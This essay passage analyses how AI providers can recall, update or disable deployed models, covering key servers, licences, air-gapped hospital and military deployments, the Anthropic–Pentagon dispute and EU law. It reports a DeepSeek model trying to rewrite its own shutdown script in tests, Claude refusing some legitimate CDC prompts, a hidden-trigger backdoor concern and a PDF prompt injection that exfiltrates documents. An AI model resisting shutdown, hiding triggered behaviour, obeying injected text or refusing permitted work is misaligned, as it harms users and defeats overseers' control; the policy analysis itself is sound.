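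Other developers release a complete model but try to prevent users from removing its safeguards. One method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out whole scientific fields can make a model more resistant to later retraining. Filtering works less well for simple behaviours such as refusing harmful requests. In one project it took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. It does not slow the model down, and the user can work offline indefinitely.

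Casper and colleagues also conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work burdensome. In *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) find that recent, more elaborate methods for releasing weights "securely" offer only informal guarantees, and that a prominent one did not meet its own goals. A model that nobody could alter would still be no easier to recall, and the decimal error would be as permanent as the safeguards, so even the user could not repair it.

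### When the key server fails

A single failure or theft at the key server could again stop every pharmacy's assistant. NVIDIA's design withholds the key whenever the server is unavailable, so a copy that restarts during an outage can't run, just as if the provider had deliberately recalled it. A thief who controls the server could also hand out keys for the faulty version.

One response is to divide the key among several servers. In *EigenAI* (2026), a system for running models so that outsiders can verify the results, no single server holds the whole key. Any *t* of the *n* servers can supply it together, and each releases its share only to a protected area that passes attestation. If three of five servers are enough and each is down 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the key is unavailable for about 5 minutes a year, compared with 88 hours for a single server. The gain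 is much smaller if all five run the same software and one bad update stops them together, so the servers should run different software.

Sharing also changes who can order a recall. If a copy needs *t* of *n* shares to run, *n* − *t* + 1 holders have to refuse before it stops, which is three holders when the copy needs three of five shares. If the provider controls three of the servers, it can disable every copy alone, but every copy also stops if the provider goes bankrupt and its servers close. If it controls only two, the other three can keep the pharmacies running after a bankruptcy, but they can also overrule a recall. No choice of *t* and *n* lets the provider disable copies without anyone else's consent and also protects users from the provider.

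For chip licences, Petrie recommends storing backups of the signing keys in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft affects only some of them. If a network outage outlasts a licence, someone could carry new licences to the chips on a storage device. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies a similar weakness in another design, where a separate processor supervises everything that enters or leaves an AI chip. That processor is easier to armour than circuits scattered across the chip, but it is a single point of failure.

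Records can at least make misuse visible. NVIDIA recommends recording who stopped the release of a key in an emergency, why, what it affected and how recovery will be approved. Its design records every decision about a key in a security log. A provider could publish these entries without customers' names, so that pharmacists and regulators could tell a safety recall from an attempt to push customers onto a more expensive version. According to *From Models to Services*, Apple already publishes the software images for its Private Cloud Compute service, which lets outsiders inspect what the servers are supposed to run. However, a published log won't restart a pharmacy's assistant, and some customers will reject any switch controlled by a supplier, even if its use is well documented.

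### The locks against three kinds of user

For passive users, such locks add little to automatic updates. A provider would accept the drawbacks mainly because of users who oppose updates or shutdown, but the table shows that some of these users can get around each lock.

| Lock | Passive user | Unreachable copy | Opposed user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights with an attested key | The old version stops at its next start or renewal; the user must then accept the new one | Stops at its next start or renewal, even if it has no fault | Holds unless the hardware protection fails or someone leaks decrypted weights |
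| Part of the model on the provider's server | Receives the repair at once without doing anything | Works only while connected, so the provider can correct even a copy it doesn't know about | Holds if the missing part is hard to replace or do without |
| Chip with an operating licence | The licence can stop the chip but cannot repair the model | Stops when the allowance runs out, along with everything else on the chip | Can move a small model to an unlicensed chip; large operations would find this harder |
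| Key or resistance built into the weights | Keeps the old version until they install a new key or file | Keeps running | Can keep using an old key, or pay the cost of retraining |

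## Local deployment for customers who refuse a supplier's switch

The customers most likely to reject a supplier's switch are those for whom a sudden stop could be a disaster. Armed forces, hospitals, electricity companies and some governments run important software on closed networks, which have no connection to the internet. Armies do this to protect secrets and to keep their tools working if an enemy cuts the cables, hospitals to protect patients' records, and power companies to keep intruders away from the computers that control the grid. AI already runs on such networks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it was the first frontier AI company to put models on the US government's classified networks and that it has supported the military since June 2024.

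A licence lease or a key server doesn't suit these customers, because a copy that can't reach the server eventually stops. The provider has to supply a copy that runs without either and deliver corrections another way.

### How a correction gets in

Suppose 60 hospitals run a program that examines CT scans of the head and moves suspected brain bleeds to the front of the radiologists' queue. The provider discovers that the program misses some bleeds on images from a new type of scanner. A correction might reach a hospital's closed network like this:

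1. Package. The provider signs a package containing the new weights, any changed program files and a note of what is different.
2. Transfer. Hospital staff download the package on a separate computer, check it for malware and carry it across on a drive. They can check the signature offline.
3. Tests. On a spare machine, staff run the old and new versions on stored scans whose diagnoses they already know.
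4. Installation. The hospital installs the new version at a quiet hour and keeps the old one in case something goes wrong.
5. Confirmation. Somebody tells the provider which version the hospital now runs.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a similar routine for Claude at the US Department of Defense. Each new version completely replaces the old one. The Department and outside cloud companies test each version's security and evaluate its answers to prompts that imitate real work before the Department uses it. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these evaluations, and it can't see what the Department types into the model.

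If a hospital needs three days to transfer a corrected version, a week to test it and four days to find a quiet night to install it, its patients depend on the faulty version for two weeks.

### Why the customer wants to know first

Test results hold only for the version tested. Suppose the repaired CT program finds more bleeds but flags 25 scans a day instead of 10. A hospital that knows this can put a second radiologist on duty. If the supplier installs the new version overnight without notice, a patient with a real bleed may wait while the radiologist reviews false alarms.

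A safeguard that suits the general public can also obstruct a specialist's work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. According to the District Court, Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this. A provider that forced a stricter filter on every copy could cause the same problem for customers who had tested the previous filter.

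Medical-device law deals with this problem by having manufacturers plan changes in advance. In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to return to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan". For AI software, the FDA expects the plan to describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

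The plan for the CT program might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the new version finds at least as many bleeds as the old one in a fixed set of test scans and keeps false alarms below a stated limit. The provider could then fix the scanner fault without a new application, but couldn't use the plan to start selling the program for use on children.

Such a plan speeds up only the repairs that somebody foresaw, and it doesn't oblige a hospital to install them. US law on the cybersecurity of connected medical devices similarly requires manufacturers to make security patches available, but not to ensure that every hospital installs them. This poses a difficulty for premise 4 of the argument for a remote switch, the premise that the provider must bring about the correction.

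### Whether Anthropic could switch off Claude at the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute about a supplier's power over a customer's closed network reached the US courts. Anthropic's terms barred the Defense Department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused in February, and in March the Department declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

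Part of the Department's case was technical. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* quotes a March court filing which warned that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" or alter the model's behaviour before or during military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with the company, said its leaders were reasonably likely to do so.

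Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) replied that the company had "no back door or remote kill switch". Its staff can't log in to a Department system to change a running model, and its engineers can access one only if the Department lets them. The government version of Claude includes a tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't intervene. The company had no technical means of enforcing its terms, even for the two forbidden uses.

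The Department then changed its argument. Michael's first declaration, dated 17 March, warned of a shutdown, but his second, a week later, discussed only the risk from model updates. The Department's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not its "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version.

On 27 August the District Court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found it undisputed that the company had no access to deployed models. Much of the technical evidence came from Anthropic's own head of public sector business, which would normally be a reason for caution, but the Department didn't rebut his account and relied on his description of the testing.

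A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other, broader law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority responded to the kill switch point by noting that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Department can't use systems that stay "trapped in amber". Judge Katsas found in the majority opinion that it was reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent it from performing national-security functions (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at deliberate, deceptive subversion and thought it did not cover a supplier that openly enforces its restrictions.

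On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

The courts disagreed more about the law than about the technology. A supplier that cannot change a running copy can still have a great deal of influence over the next version. The customer's tests limit that influence, but they find some kinds of manipulation much more easily than others. If a new Claude refused to help plan an operation, testers who gave it realistic military tasks would probably notice. They would be less likely to catch a model that behaved normally until it received a rare phrase that nobody had thought to try. The District Court pointed out that the Department had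 not explained in its record why its tests would be insufficient, and that many other defence suppliers could also hide unwanted functions in an update.

Under this arrangement, Anthropic could neither switch off the Department's version of Claude nor recall it. If the company discovered a dangerous fault, it could warn the Department and offer a replacement, but the faulty version would run until the Department acted.

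### The fear of depending on a foreign supplier

Governments worried about foreign technology suppliers long before they used language models. The District Court says Congress passed one of the two supply chain laws in 2010 because the globalisation of the IT industry had left the Defense Department open to attack. The Department wrote its 2012 instructions with foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups in mind.

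Customers outside the United States have the same worry about American companies. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague lost access to his Microsoft email after the US government imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied suspending its services to the court itself, but European politicians have cited the case as a reason to rely less on American software. The US export-control order of June 2026 gave them another reason. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how Anthropic withdrew two hosted models for everyone within hours. A foreign ministry with a self-contained copy on its own network could have kept working.

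Even with a local copy, the ministry may still depend on the developer for repairs. *Project Greenhouse*, a 2026 paper by Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada, calls a model "fully open and sovereign" only if anyone can rebuild it from public data and code. An open-weight model fails this test if its developer keeps the training data or method private. Nobody can switch such a model off from abroad, but its users may be unable to trace a fault to the data that caused it.

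Lin and colleagues have so far built models that improve the order of search results, and they ran most of their experiments on a handful of GPUs. They aren't trying to match the leading general-purpose models, and they expect early systems to combine their own components with proprietary ones. A government could probably afford this kind of independence for a narrow tool, but matching a leading general-purpose model would cost far more.

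A domestic supplier can cause the same unease. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects to the uncertainty created when a mission-critical AI supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its technology. That phrase describes Anthropic's contract terms better than its technical powers, and the company had offered to state in writing that it claimed no veto over operations. A commander might still worry about what happens when the contract comes up for renewal.

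### A duty to install instead of a switch

Anthropic suggested less severe remedies than exclusion, including acceptance criteria for its models and limits for particular missions. These would protect the customer from the supplier. A contract can also require the customer to do what a remote switch would otherwise do, to protect patients and the public from a faulty copy.

The CT provider could require hospitals to install a safety correction within 14 days of receiving it. A hospital whose tests went badly could refuse the new version, but it would have to explain why and keep the faulty function off until the two sides found another repair. Power companies already have similar duties. CIP-007-6, a security standard for the North American grid, requires operators to assess new security patches at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install the relevant ones or write a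 dated plan for reducing the risk without them.

If a hospital takes 30 head scans a day on the new scanner, the faulty program will sort 420 of them before the 14-day deadline and could miss brain bleeds throughout that time. The hospital therefore also needs its own stop control and a duty to use it within, say, 24 hours of a serious warning, which would reduce the number to about 30. The warning can be a phone call or a one-line message telling users to stop using the model. Even a ship with a poor connection can receive such a message long before it can download several gigabytes of weights.

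Stopping the program is safe only if the hospital has a fallback. Radiologists can go back to deciding for themselves which scans to read first. An organisation that has built one model into many of its systems will find it harder to manage without it. The Defense Department gave its own units up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic took the long phase-out as evidence that the supposed danger wasn't urgent, but it may also show how long a large organisation needs to replace a model. A contract could require the customer to keep a fallback ready and practise switching to it twice a year. The previous version of the model can serve as the fallback only if it doesn't have the same fault.

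The provider also needs proof of which version is in use. Hospital staff can calculate the fingerprint of each installed file and send in the results, which would reveal a forgotten server still running the old version, but a dishonest customer could copy the correct fingerprint from the package. Attested hardware would provide better evidence, and staff could carry its signed report out on a drive. An army may consider even its version number secret, so an inspector with security clearance might have to check on site.

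These duties work best for passive customers. A hospital that might have put the update off now has a deadline and a penalty for missing it, and with only 60 customers the provider can telephone the late ones. The provider can also handle offline copies by delivering the package by hand, as long as it knows who has them, but it cannot reach a copy that an employee has taken home.

A customer who opposes an update can break the contract and keep the old version running. If the customer is a hospital, the provider can sue, and a regulator may be able to order the hospital to stop. Outsiders can do much less about an army, and the EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. The provider can refuse to supply the next version, but that leaves the faulty old one in service.

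A supplier can therefore reasonably agree to give up the remote switch for 60 known hospitals that have engineers and a regulator. The same arrangement would work badly for 10,000 small pharmacies, because few of them could test a new model or keep a spare machine for testing. Automatic updates would suit the pharmacies better.

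## Licences that reserve a right to update or stop a model

The CT provider can set its hospitals a 14-day deadline because it signs a contract with each of them. A developer that publishes weights for anyone to download has no direct contact with most of its users. However, it could write a duty to update into the licence attached to the files, which sets out what people may do with them.

A licence can make it unlawful to keep using a faulty model, but it can't stop the model from running. If the provider withdraws its legal permission, a pharmacy's copy keeps running until somebody reads the notice and acts on it. When a licence lease runs out, by contrast, the copy stops even if the pharmacist is on holiday.

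A licence still applies where remote commands can't reach, such as to a bare weights file on a computer that never goes online. It also lets the developer forbid one use and allow another. If one company uses a model to prevent accidents and another uses it to track people in the street, an off switch would stop both, but a licence can forbid the tracking and still allow the accident prevention.

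### Why permission usually lasts

MIT and Apache 2.0 are permissive licences. They let people use, change and share a work for almost any purpose as long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 describes its copyright permission as irrevocable. MIT doesn't mention revocation, as Gagnon and colleagues point out, so its permanence depends on the shared understanding that anyone who receives a work under an open-source licence can keep using it under the same terms indefinitely. If the pharmacy provider released version 2.4 under stricter terms, users could still use and share version 2.3 under the old ones. For the same reason, copies of WizardLM-2 stayed lawful after Microsoft deleted the original.

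Some open-source licences withdraw permissions because of something the user does. Version 3 of the GPL requires people who distribute modified versions to share their source code. A user who breaks its terms loses permission automatically, but can regain it by correcting the breach within a set period. Apache 2.0 withdraws its patent permission from anyone who sues claiming that the licensed work infringes a patent. Neither rule would stop a pharmacist from running a faulty model, because running it doesn't break the licence terms or involve a patent lawsuit.

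The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to run, study, change and share software, doesn't consider software free if the developer can revoke the licence or add restrictions when the user has done nothing wrong. A permanent licence also matters to a company that builds a product on a free component. The company usually hasn't paid for the component or negotiated any terms, so the licence is its only assurance that it can keep using it.

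### Clauses that reserve remote control

Several AI developers have tried to keep some control over their models after release. In 2022 the image generator Stable Diffusion came with a licence from the OpenRAIL-M family, which permits broad use of a model but forbids a list of uses. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence in clause 2. But clause 7, "Updates and Runtime Restrictions", reserves the right to "restrict (remotely or otherwise)" any use that violates the licence and to update the model "through electronic means". It also requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version.

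The two clauses are compatible, because the permission is subject to the licence's other terms and the right to restrict covers only violations. But this limit makes the right to restrict a poor tool for recalling a model. Suppose a greeting-card company uses the model, and the developer discovers that it sometimes reproduces the faces of real people from its training pictures. The company hasn't violated the licence by running the model, so the developer can't use the right to restrict and has to rely on the duty to update.

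The card company might also have good arguments against that duty. Downloading a new file takes little effort, but if the new version draws in a different style, the company might have to redo 300 designs, and a court could find that unreasonable. The company could also argue that a successor published separately is a different model, because the licence defines the model as the weights that accompany it. And the licence doesn't provide for termination if a user fails to update.

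The duty can also disappear when somebody modifies the model. People who share a derivative must pass on the list of forbidden uses but may otherwise choose their own terms, so a customer who gets the model from them might have no duty to install the original developer's corrections. The pharmacy assistant could hardly use this licence, since one of the forbidden uses is giving medical advice.

Later licences kept the right to restrict a model remotely more consistently than the duty to update it. The OpenRAIL-M licence from BigCode, a project that develops code-writing models, includes the same right, according to ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licences. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek (2023) kept the heading "Updates and Runtime Restrictions" in the licence for its early models, but the text below it does not mention updates.

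Google included the duty when it launched its Gemma models in February 2024. The programmer Willison (2024) noticed the clause on launch day and objected that one of the biggest benefits of running your own model is protection from updates that break carefully tested prompts. The April 2026 version of Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* no longer contains the duty and states only that Google may update Gemma from time to time.

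Google's terms also go further than the other two licences. They let Google restrict any use that it "reasonably believes" violates them, without first proving a violation. If a user breaks the terms, Google can end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy of Gemma and of any derivative. The terms also incorporate a separate list of forbidden uses, and the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* reserves Google's right to change that list. If Google discovered that Gemma invents criminal records, it could in principle add background checks to the list and end the agreement with any company that kept using Gemma for them. It is less clear whether a new prohibition binds someone who accepted the old list.

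| Licence | Can the developer restrict use remotely? | Must the user update? | Can a user who breaks no rule lose permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT and Apache 2.0 | No | No | No |
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | If the use violates the licence | Yes, with reasonable efforts | No |
| DeepSeek, 2023 | If the use violates the licence | No | No |
| Gemma, before version 4 | If Google reasonably believes that the use violates the terms | Yes in February 2024, no by April 2026 | Not directly, but Google may forbid more uses |

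### Whether anything stood behind the words

There was no technical means of enforcing these clauses on downloaded weights, and Google, DeepSeek and the makers of Stable Diffusion do not appear to have used them against a downloaded copy. Gagnon and colleagues concede that git, the system behind most sites for sharing code and models, has no effective "kill switch".

The clauses make more sense for a model that the developer also hosts. The OpenRAIL-M licence counts offering a model over a network as a form of distribution, and a developer can easily cut off a customer of its own service. *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, which gives guidance on a related licence, lets the licensor decide whether and how to enforce the terms, based partly on how it has made the model available. A developer may also want permission in advance, in case it later supplies a program that can install updates or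 switch the model off.

The same guidance argues that use restrictions deter people even if nobody is actively enforcing them, because enforcement is always possible. That is plausible for a bank whose lawyers read every licence, but much less so for a fraudster. The guidance also warns that the restrictions might not be enough against some kinds of misuse.

### A licence that the developer can change

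Gagnon and colleagues, a group made up largely of Canadian lawyers, want developers to be able to correct a published model by changing its licence. They would add a paragraph to existing open-source licences and mark the result with an M for "modifiable", as in M-MIT or M-Apache 2.0. The paragraph gives the developer a right to do any of the following:

- require users to switch to a new version
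- forbid particular uses
- require users to stop using the model altogether

A developer has to reserve all of these rights or none. Each right applies even to users who have complied with every term. The Stable Diffusion licence reached such users only through its vague duty to update.

The proposal limits how a developer may use these powers. A change must apply uniformly to everyone in a similar position, so the developer can't single out a competitor or punish someone who has sued it. The developer must also act in good faith and on grounds it can reasonably demonstrate. Acceptable grounds are harm to society, legal liability for the developer, and shortcomings such as bias or failed safeguards, but not a wish to charge for a model that was free.

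New restrictions have to be clear enough for users to follow. A ban on "evil purposes" would be too subjective, and an order to run the model in a particular technical environment would be too arbitrary. But a developer could require an assessment of the model's likely effects before anyone uses it.

Anyone who has passed the model on must also pass on the notice, at least in the same way they distributed the model. Users then get time to comply, and how much they get should depend on how serious the problem is and how hard the change will be.

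The group's main example is a model that analyses body movements to prevent accidents at work, partly by studying people's gait (how they walk). After publishing it, the developer learns that somebody is using the gait analysis for mass surveillance, and bans that use for everybody without naming the culprit. It then learns that employers are using gait analysis to decide which workers need a break, and that the model puts women at a significant disadvantage. It bans gait analysis and offers software or services to deal with the bias. If there were too many abuses, or if the model turned out to contain hidden behaviour that testing had missed, the developer could consider revoking the licence. In each case users would have 30 days to comply.

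Thirty days suits the employers, who may need to rewrite a rota and find another way to schedule breaks. It would be far too long for the pharmacy assistant, and the provider could demand a stop within a day on the principle that the deadline should fit the danger. The draft licence text requires users to add the notice to their files "immediately", but it sets no deadline for complying and leaves that to the developer. A user who wanted a guaranteed 30 days would need that period written into the licence.

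If a newspaper sued the developer for training on its articles, the developer might revoke the licence on the ground of legal liability, to limit the damages it would have to pay, even though the model works perfectly. Every company that had built on the model would then have to replace it because of a dispute it had no part in.

### Three users who might not comply

Suppose the pharmacy provider had published its model under M-MIT, and now orders everyone to replace version 2.3 with version 2.4.

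The village pharmacist who clicked "later" probably won't see an order to update or stop using the model, just as she would miss a warning on its download page. A pharmacy chain might be more likely to notice, because large companies use tools that monitor the licences of the components in their software. If the pharmacist got her copy through a supplier, the supplier has to pass the order on, but Gagnon and colleagues recognise that many of the projects between a developer and its users are abandoned. The order helps most with someone who hears of it and needs a reason to act, such as a manager who has to justify the cost of an update.

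A provider can't write to or sue an anonymous downloader without finding out who they are. DeepSeek's licence FAQ told developers that they could use its models without applying or registering, which was typical of open releases. Gagnon and colleagues suggest a simple mailing list that wouldn't require real names. They admit that some people would see compulsory registration as gatekeeping, and that the developer would become responsible for protecting the addresses. A list would also miss everyone who got the file from somebody else.

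A revocable licence is more useful for stopping further distribution of anonymous copies. Under US copyright law, a hub can avoid liability for what its users upload if it removes infringing files when the rights holder complains. A mirror of an Apache-licensed model does not infringe copyright, but if the provider had revoked an M-Apache licence, it could argue that the mirror no longer had permission. The hub would then have a legal reason to remove the mirror, even if nobody knew who had uploaded it.

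That argument assumes that copyright protects model weights, which is unsettled because a training program, not a person, calculates them. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the licence can still bind people as a contract, but only if they have agreed to it. Someone who downloads the weights from a torrent may not have agreed to it.

A developer would find it hard to sue a Portuguese pharmacy that kept using a forbidden version. The older Gemma terms require disputes to be heard in the courts of Santa Clara County, California, and DeepSeek's 2023 licence requires them to be heard in Hangzhou. A developer that won there would normally still need a Portuguese court to recognise the judgment, and few would pay for that over one copy of a free model. The draft wording for M-MIT and M-Apache doesn't specify a court. If the user is a consumer, the law on unfair contract terms may also prevent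 the developer from relying on the clause.

Users can also lose a model that has no fault because of where they are. The proposal lets a developer exclude a territory in good faith if the law there doesn't allow the developer to disclaim liability. Gagnon and colleagues note that in Quebec nobody can validly disclaim liability for bodily injury. A developer of medical software might therefore exclude Quebec, and pharmacies there would have to give up a model that pharmacies in Ontario could keep.

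None of this would stop a fraudster who has removed the filter and is already breaking the law. It might help the provider sue if the police identified him, but by then a court would probably have other reasons to stop him.

### Objections and replies

A model under an M-licence is not free by the Free Software Foundation's definition. Gagnon and colleagues reply that the Foundation's exception for users who do "wrong" is vague, and that licences already end when users breach their terms. This does not answer the objection, because an M-licence also takes permission away from users who have kept to the terms.

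Their other reply is stronger. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source, doesn't list irrevocability among its ten criteria. But one of those criteria forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour, and a ban on surveillance by gait analysis seems to break that rule. A model might therefore count as open source only until its developer first banned a use. A developer would also have to check that it still qualified for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, although *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, reports that the European Commission's guidelines allow reasonable restrictions aimed at safety.

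Businesses have the more practical worry that they might build a product on a model and then lose the right to use it. Gagnon and colleagues accept that this would deter some businesses. They answer that companies increasingly design their software to run on several language models, to benefit from new ones and to avoid depending on one supplier. Such a company could replace a revoked model with another. They also argue that some developers would publish more if they could change their minds later, so users might gain models that would otherwise stay private.

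The first answer applies better to a program that sends general questions to a large model than to a specialised one. The Danish company that trained the pharmacy model on Danish leaflets would have to repeat its training and tests on a replacement. Gagnon and colleagues themselves say that switching AI models takes a lot of effort, and Banyongrakkul and colleagues found that open-source projects change models much less often than ordinary software libraries. The second answer depends on how developers would behave if the licence were common, and there is little evidence about that.

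Users might worry less if they knew who could revoke a licence. Gagnon and colleagues recommend that a company reserve the right for itself, so that a single employee can't exercise it from a personal account. They also recommend that the company publish a policy on when it would act and give outside members of the project a part in the decision. The draft licence doesn't require any of these measures.

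### What Google and DeepSeek did instead

Google and DeepSeek have since moved away from licences that reserve such rights. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the first Gemma models under Apache 2.0, so Google gave up its reserved right to restrict them, though the old terms still apply to earlier models. By then people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. Google wanted developers to be able to build without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service", and presented the change as a response to their feedback.

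DeepSeek used its own licence for V2 and V3 and then switched to MIT for R1, as a contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum observed in *DeepSeek-R1*. V4, released in April 2026, also came under MIT, according to its model card (DeepSeek, 2026). The company therefore dropped the duty to update in 2023 and the right to restrict remotely after that.

In December 2026 DeepSeek adopted a policy that applies controls before a model's release. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, says one reason is that the safeguards on the company's servers don't go with the weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the research organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's filters and in 12 per cent with them.

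DeepSeek therefore decides separately whether to host a model and whether to publish its weights. If it intends a model for download, it tests that model without the server's safeguards. It compares the model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

| The model's ability in an area | Condition for publishing the weights |
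|---|---|
| Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Further risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| At least equal to the leading closed models | The same approval, plus documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek rates each area separately, so a model with a modest overall score can still face the strictest conditions because of one dangerous skill. The committee has at least seven members from the company's own teams and can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits.

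Because models are measured against their rivals, DeepSeek can also release more capable models under the standard procedure whenever any developer publishes a stronger open-weight model. The four areas concern catastrophic misuse and loss of control, not everyday mistakes. A small model that misread decimal commas could pass all these tests, and under the MIT licence DeepSeek would have no right to make anyone stop using it.

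## Consent and liability when the user does not accept a correction

DeepSeek published its models under the MIT licence, so it can only ask people to install a correction. A provider with a working update channel can install the correction itself, but it may still need the user's permission. If the user refuses and the faulty copy then injures someone, a court may have to decide whether the provider pays.

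### Automatic updates with an opt-out

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices. It doesn't apply to medical devices, which have their own law, and the pharmacy assistant may count as one. Suppose instead that a company sells a letter-drafting assistant that families install on their home computers. A researcher discovers that a sentence hidden in a PDF can make the assistant email a family's documents to a stranger.

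The company must be able to fix such a hole with an update. Where automatic updates suit the product, the European Union requires the program to install them by default within an appropriate time. The company must also tell users about each update, let them postpone it temporarily, and give them a clear and easy way to switch automatic updates off. A family therefore gets the repair without doing anything, but can refuse it.

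The Act makes no emergency exception to the opt-out, however serious the security hole. The company could leave the update optional but retire the old version's key so that version no longer starts. The Act doesn't directly address this, but a family could fairly complain that an opt-out is worthless if using it stops the program.

These rules cover only security, so the Act doesn't require an automatic correction if the assistant invents deadlines for tax appeals. Where technically feasible, companies must also supply security updates separately from new features, so that users can get a repair without accepting a redesign. That is easy if the flaw is in the program that opens PDFs, but if the company has to retrain the model, the repair may also change how the assistant writes letters.

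A recital exempts products whose users would not reasonably expect automatic updates, such as software for factory networks, where an update could interrupt work. The manufacturer must still tell those users about vulnerabilities and supply updates without delay.

The update rules apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then have to meet them only if they are substantially modified. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, even in older products. The technical standards that will spell out the requirements are behind schedule. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026), the European Commission has proposed giving their drafters two more months.

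### Changing what a consumer already has

EU consumer law also limits what a company may change after a sale. Article 19 of *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) applies when a company supplies digital content or a digital service to a consumer over a period of time, as with a yearly subscription to the letter-writing assistant. The company may make changes beyond what the product needs to stay as the contract and the law require, but only if:

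- the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it
- the consumer pays nothing extra
- the company informs the consumer clearly

If the company replaces the model with a smaller one that writes poor Welsh, a customer who writes to her relatives in Welsh suffers more than a minor loss. She can end the contract free of charge within 30 days, unless the company lets her keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still meets the legal standard.

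Closing the PDF hole keeps the product up to standard, so the company doesn't have to meet Article 19's conditions for that repair. If the same update also installs the smaller model, the company still has to meet them for the smaller model. Offering to let the customer keep the old version wouldn't take away her right to end the contract, because a version with a dangerous hole is no longer up to standard.

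Under Article 8 of the same directive, the company must tell consumers about the updates they need and supply those updates. If a consumer has received proper instructions and a warning about the consequences of not installing an update, but doesn't install it within a reasonable time, the company is not liable under the contract for defects that result solely from the missing update. None of these rules protects a pharmacy, which buys software as a business.

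### Consent to store a file on a device

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires the user's consent before anyone stores information on the user's device or reads information already there. The main exception is for storage that is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested. The rule is best known for cookie banners, but an update also stores files on a device, and a version check may read information from it.

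In May 2026 the computer scientist and lawyer Alexander Hanff accused Google of breaking this rule with its Chrome browser. His *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* (That Privacy Guy) describes a browser profile he created on 23 April for an automated test, which received no keyboard or mouse input. The next day, Chrome took less than 15 minutes to create a folder in the profile and put the weights of Gemini Nano in it. If a user deletes the file, Chrome downloads it again. Hanff argues that the exception cannot apply, because Chrome works without the model and the user hasn't asked for a service that needs it.

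Hanff's accusation, which he published on his own website with a call for regulators to act, is one expert's legal opinion. According to That Privacy Guy, Google's head of Chrome replied that users could opt out. That doesn't answer the complaint, since Article 5(3) requires consent before the download. Gouin-Peyrot (2026) reports in *Google révèle discrètement la vérité sur les téléchargements de l’IA embarquée* that Google has since changed its documentation to explain the downloads and how to stop them. According to InternetUA's *Chrome став самовільно скачувати на диск ШІ-модель розміром 20 ГБ* (2026), switching off "On-device AI" in the settings deletes the models and prevents Chrome from downloading them again.

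In the same few minutes, Chrome also installed an updated list of revoked security certificates, which helps it recognise websites it should no longer trust. Hanff objects that Chrome treated the list and the model alike. The case for applying the exception to the list is much stronger, because someone who opens a browser is asking it to connect to websites safely.

Article 5(3) contains no general exception for safety, so a provider has to connect a repair to something the user requested. This connection is plausible for a family that uses the letter-writing assistant every day and has never mentioned updates, but it is much harder to make if the family has explicitly refused the repair. The simplest solution is to ask for permission to install updates when the user first installs the program. This would also fit the Cyber Resilience Act, as long as the user can later withdraw that permission.

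### The blocked car battery

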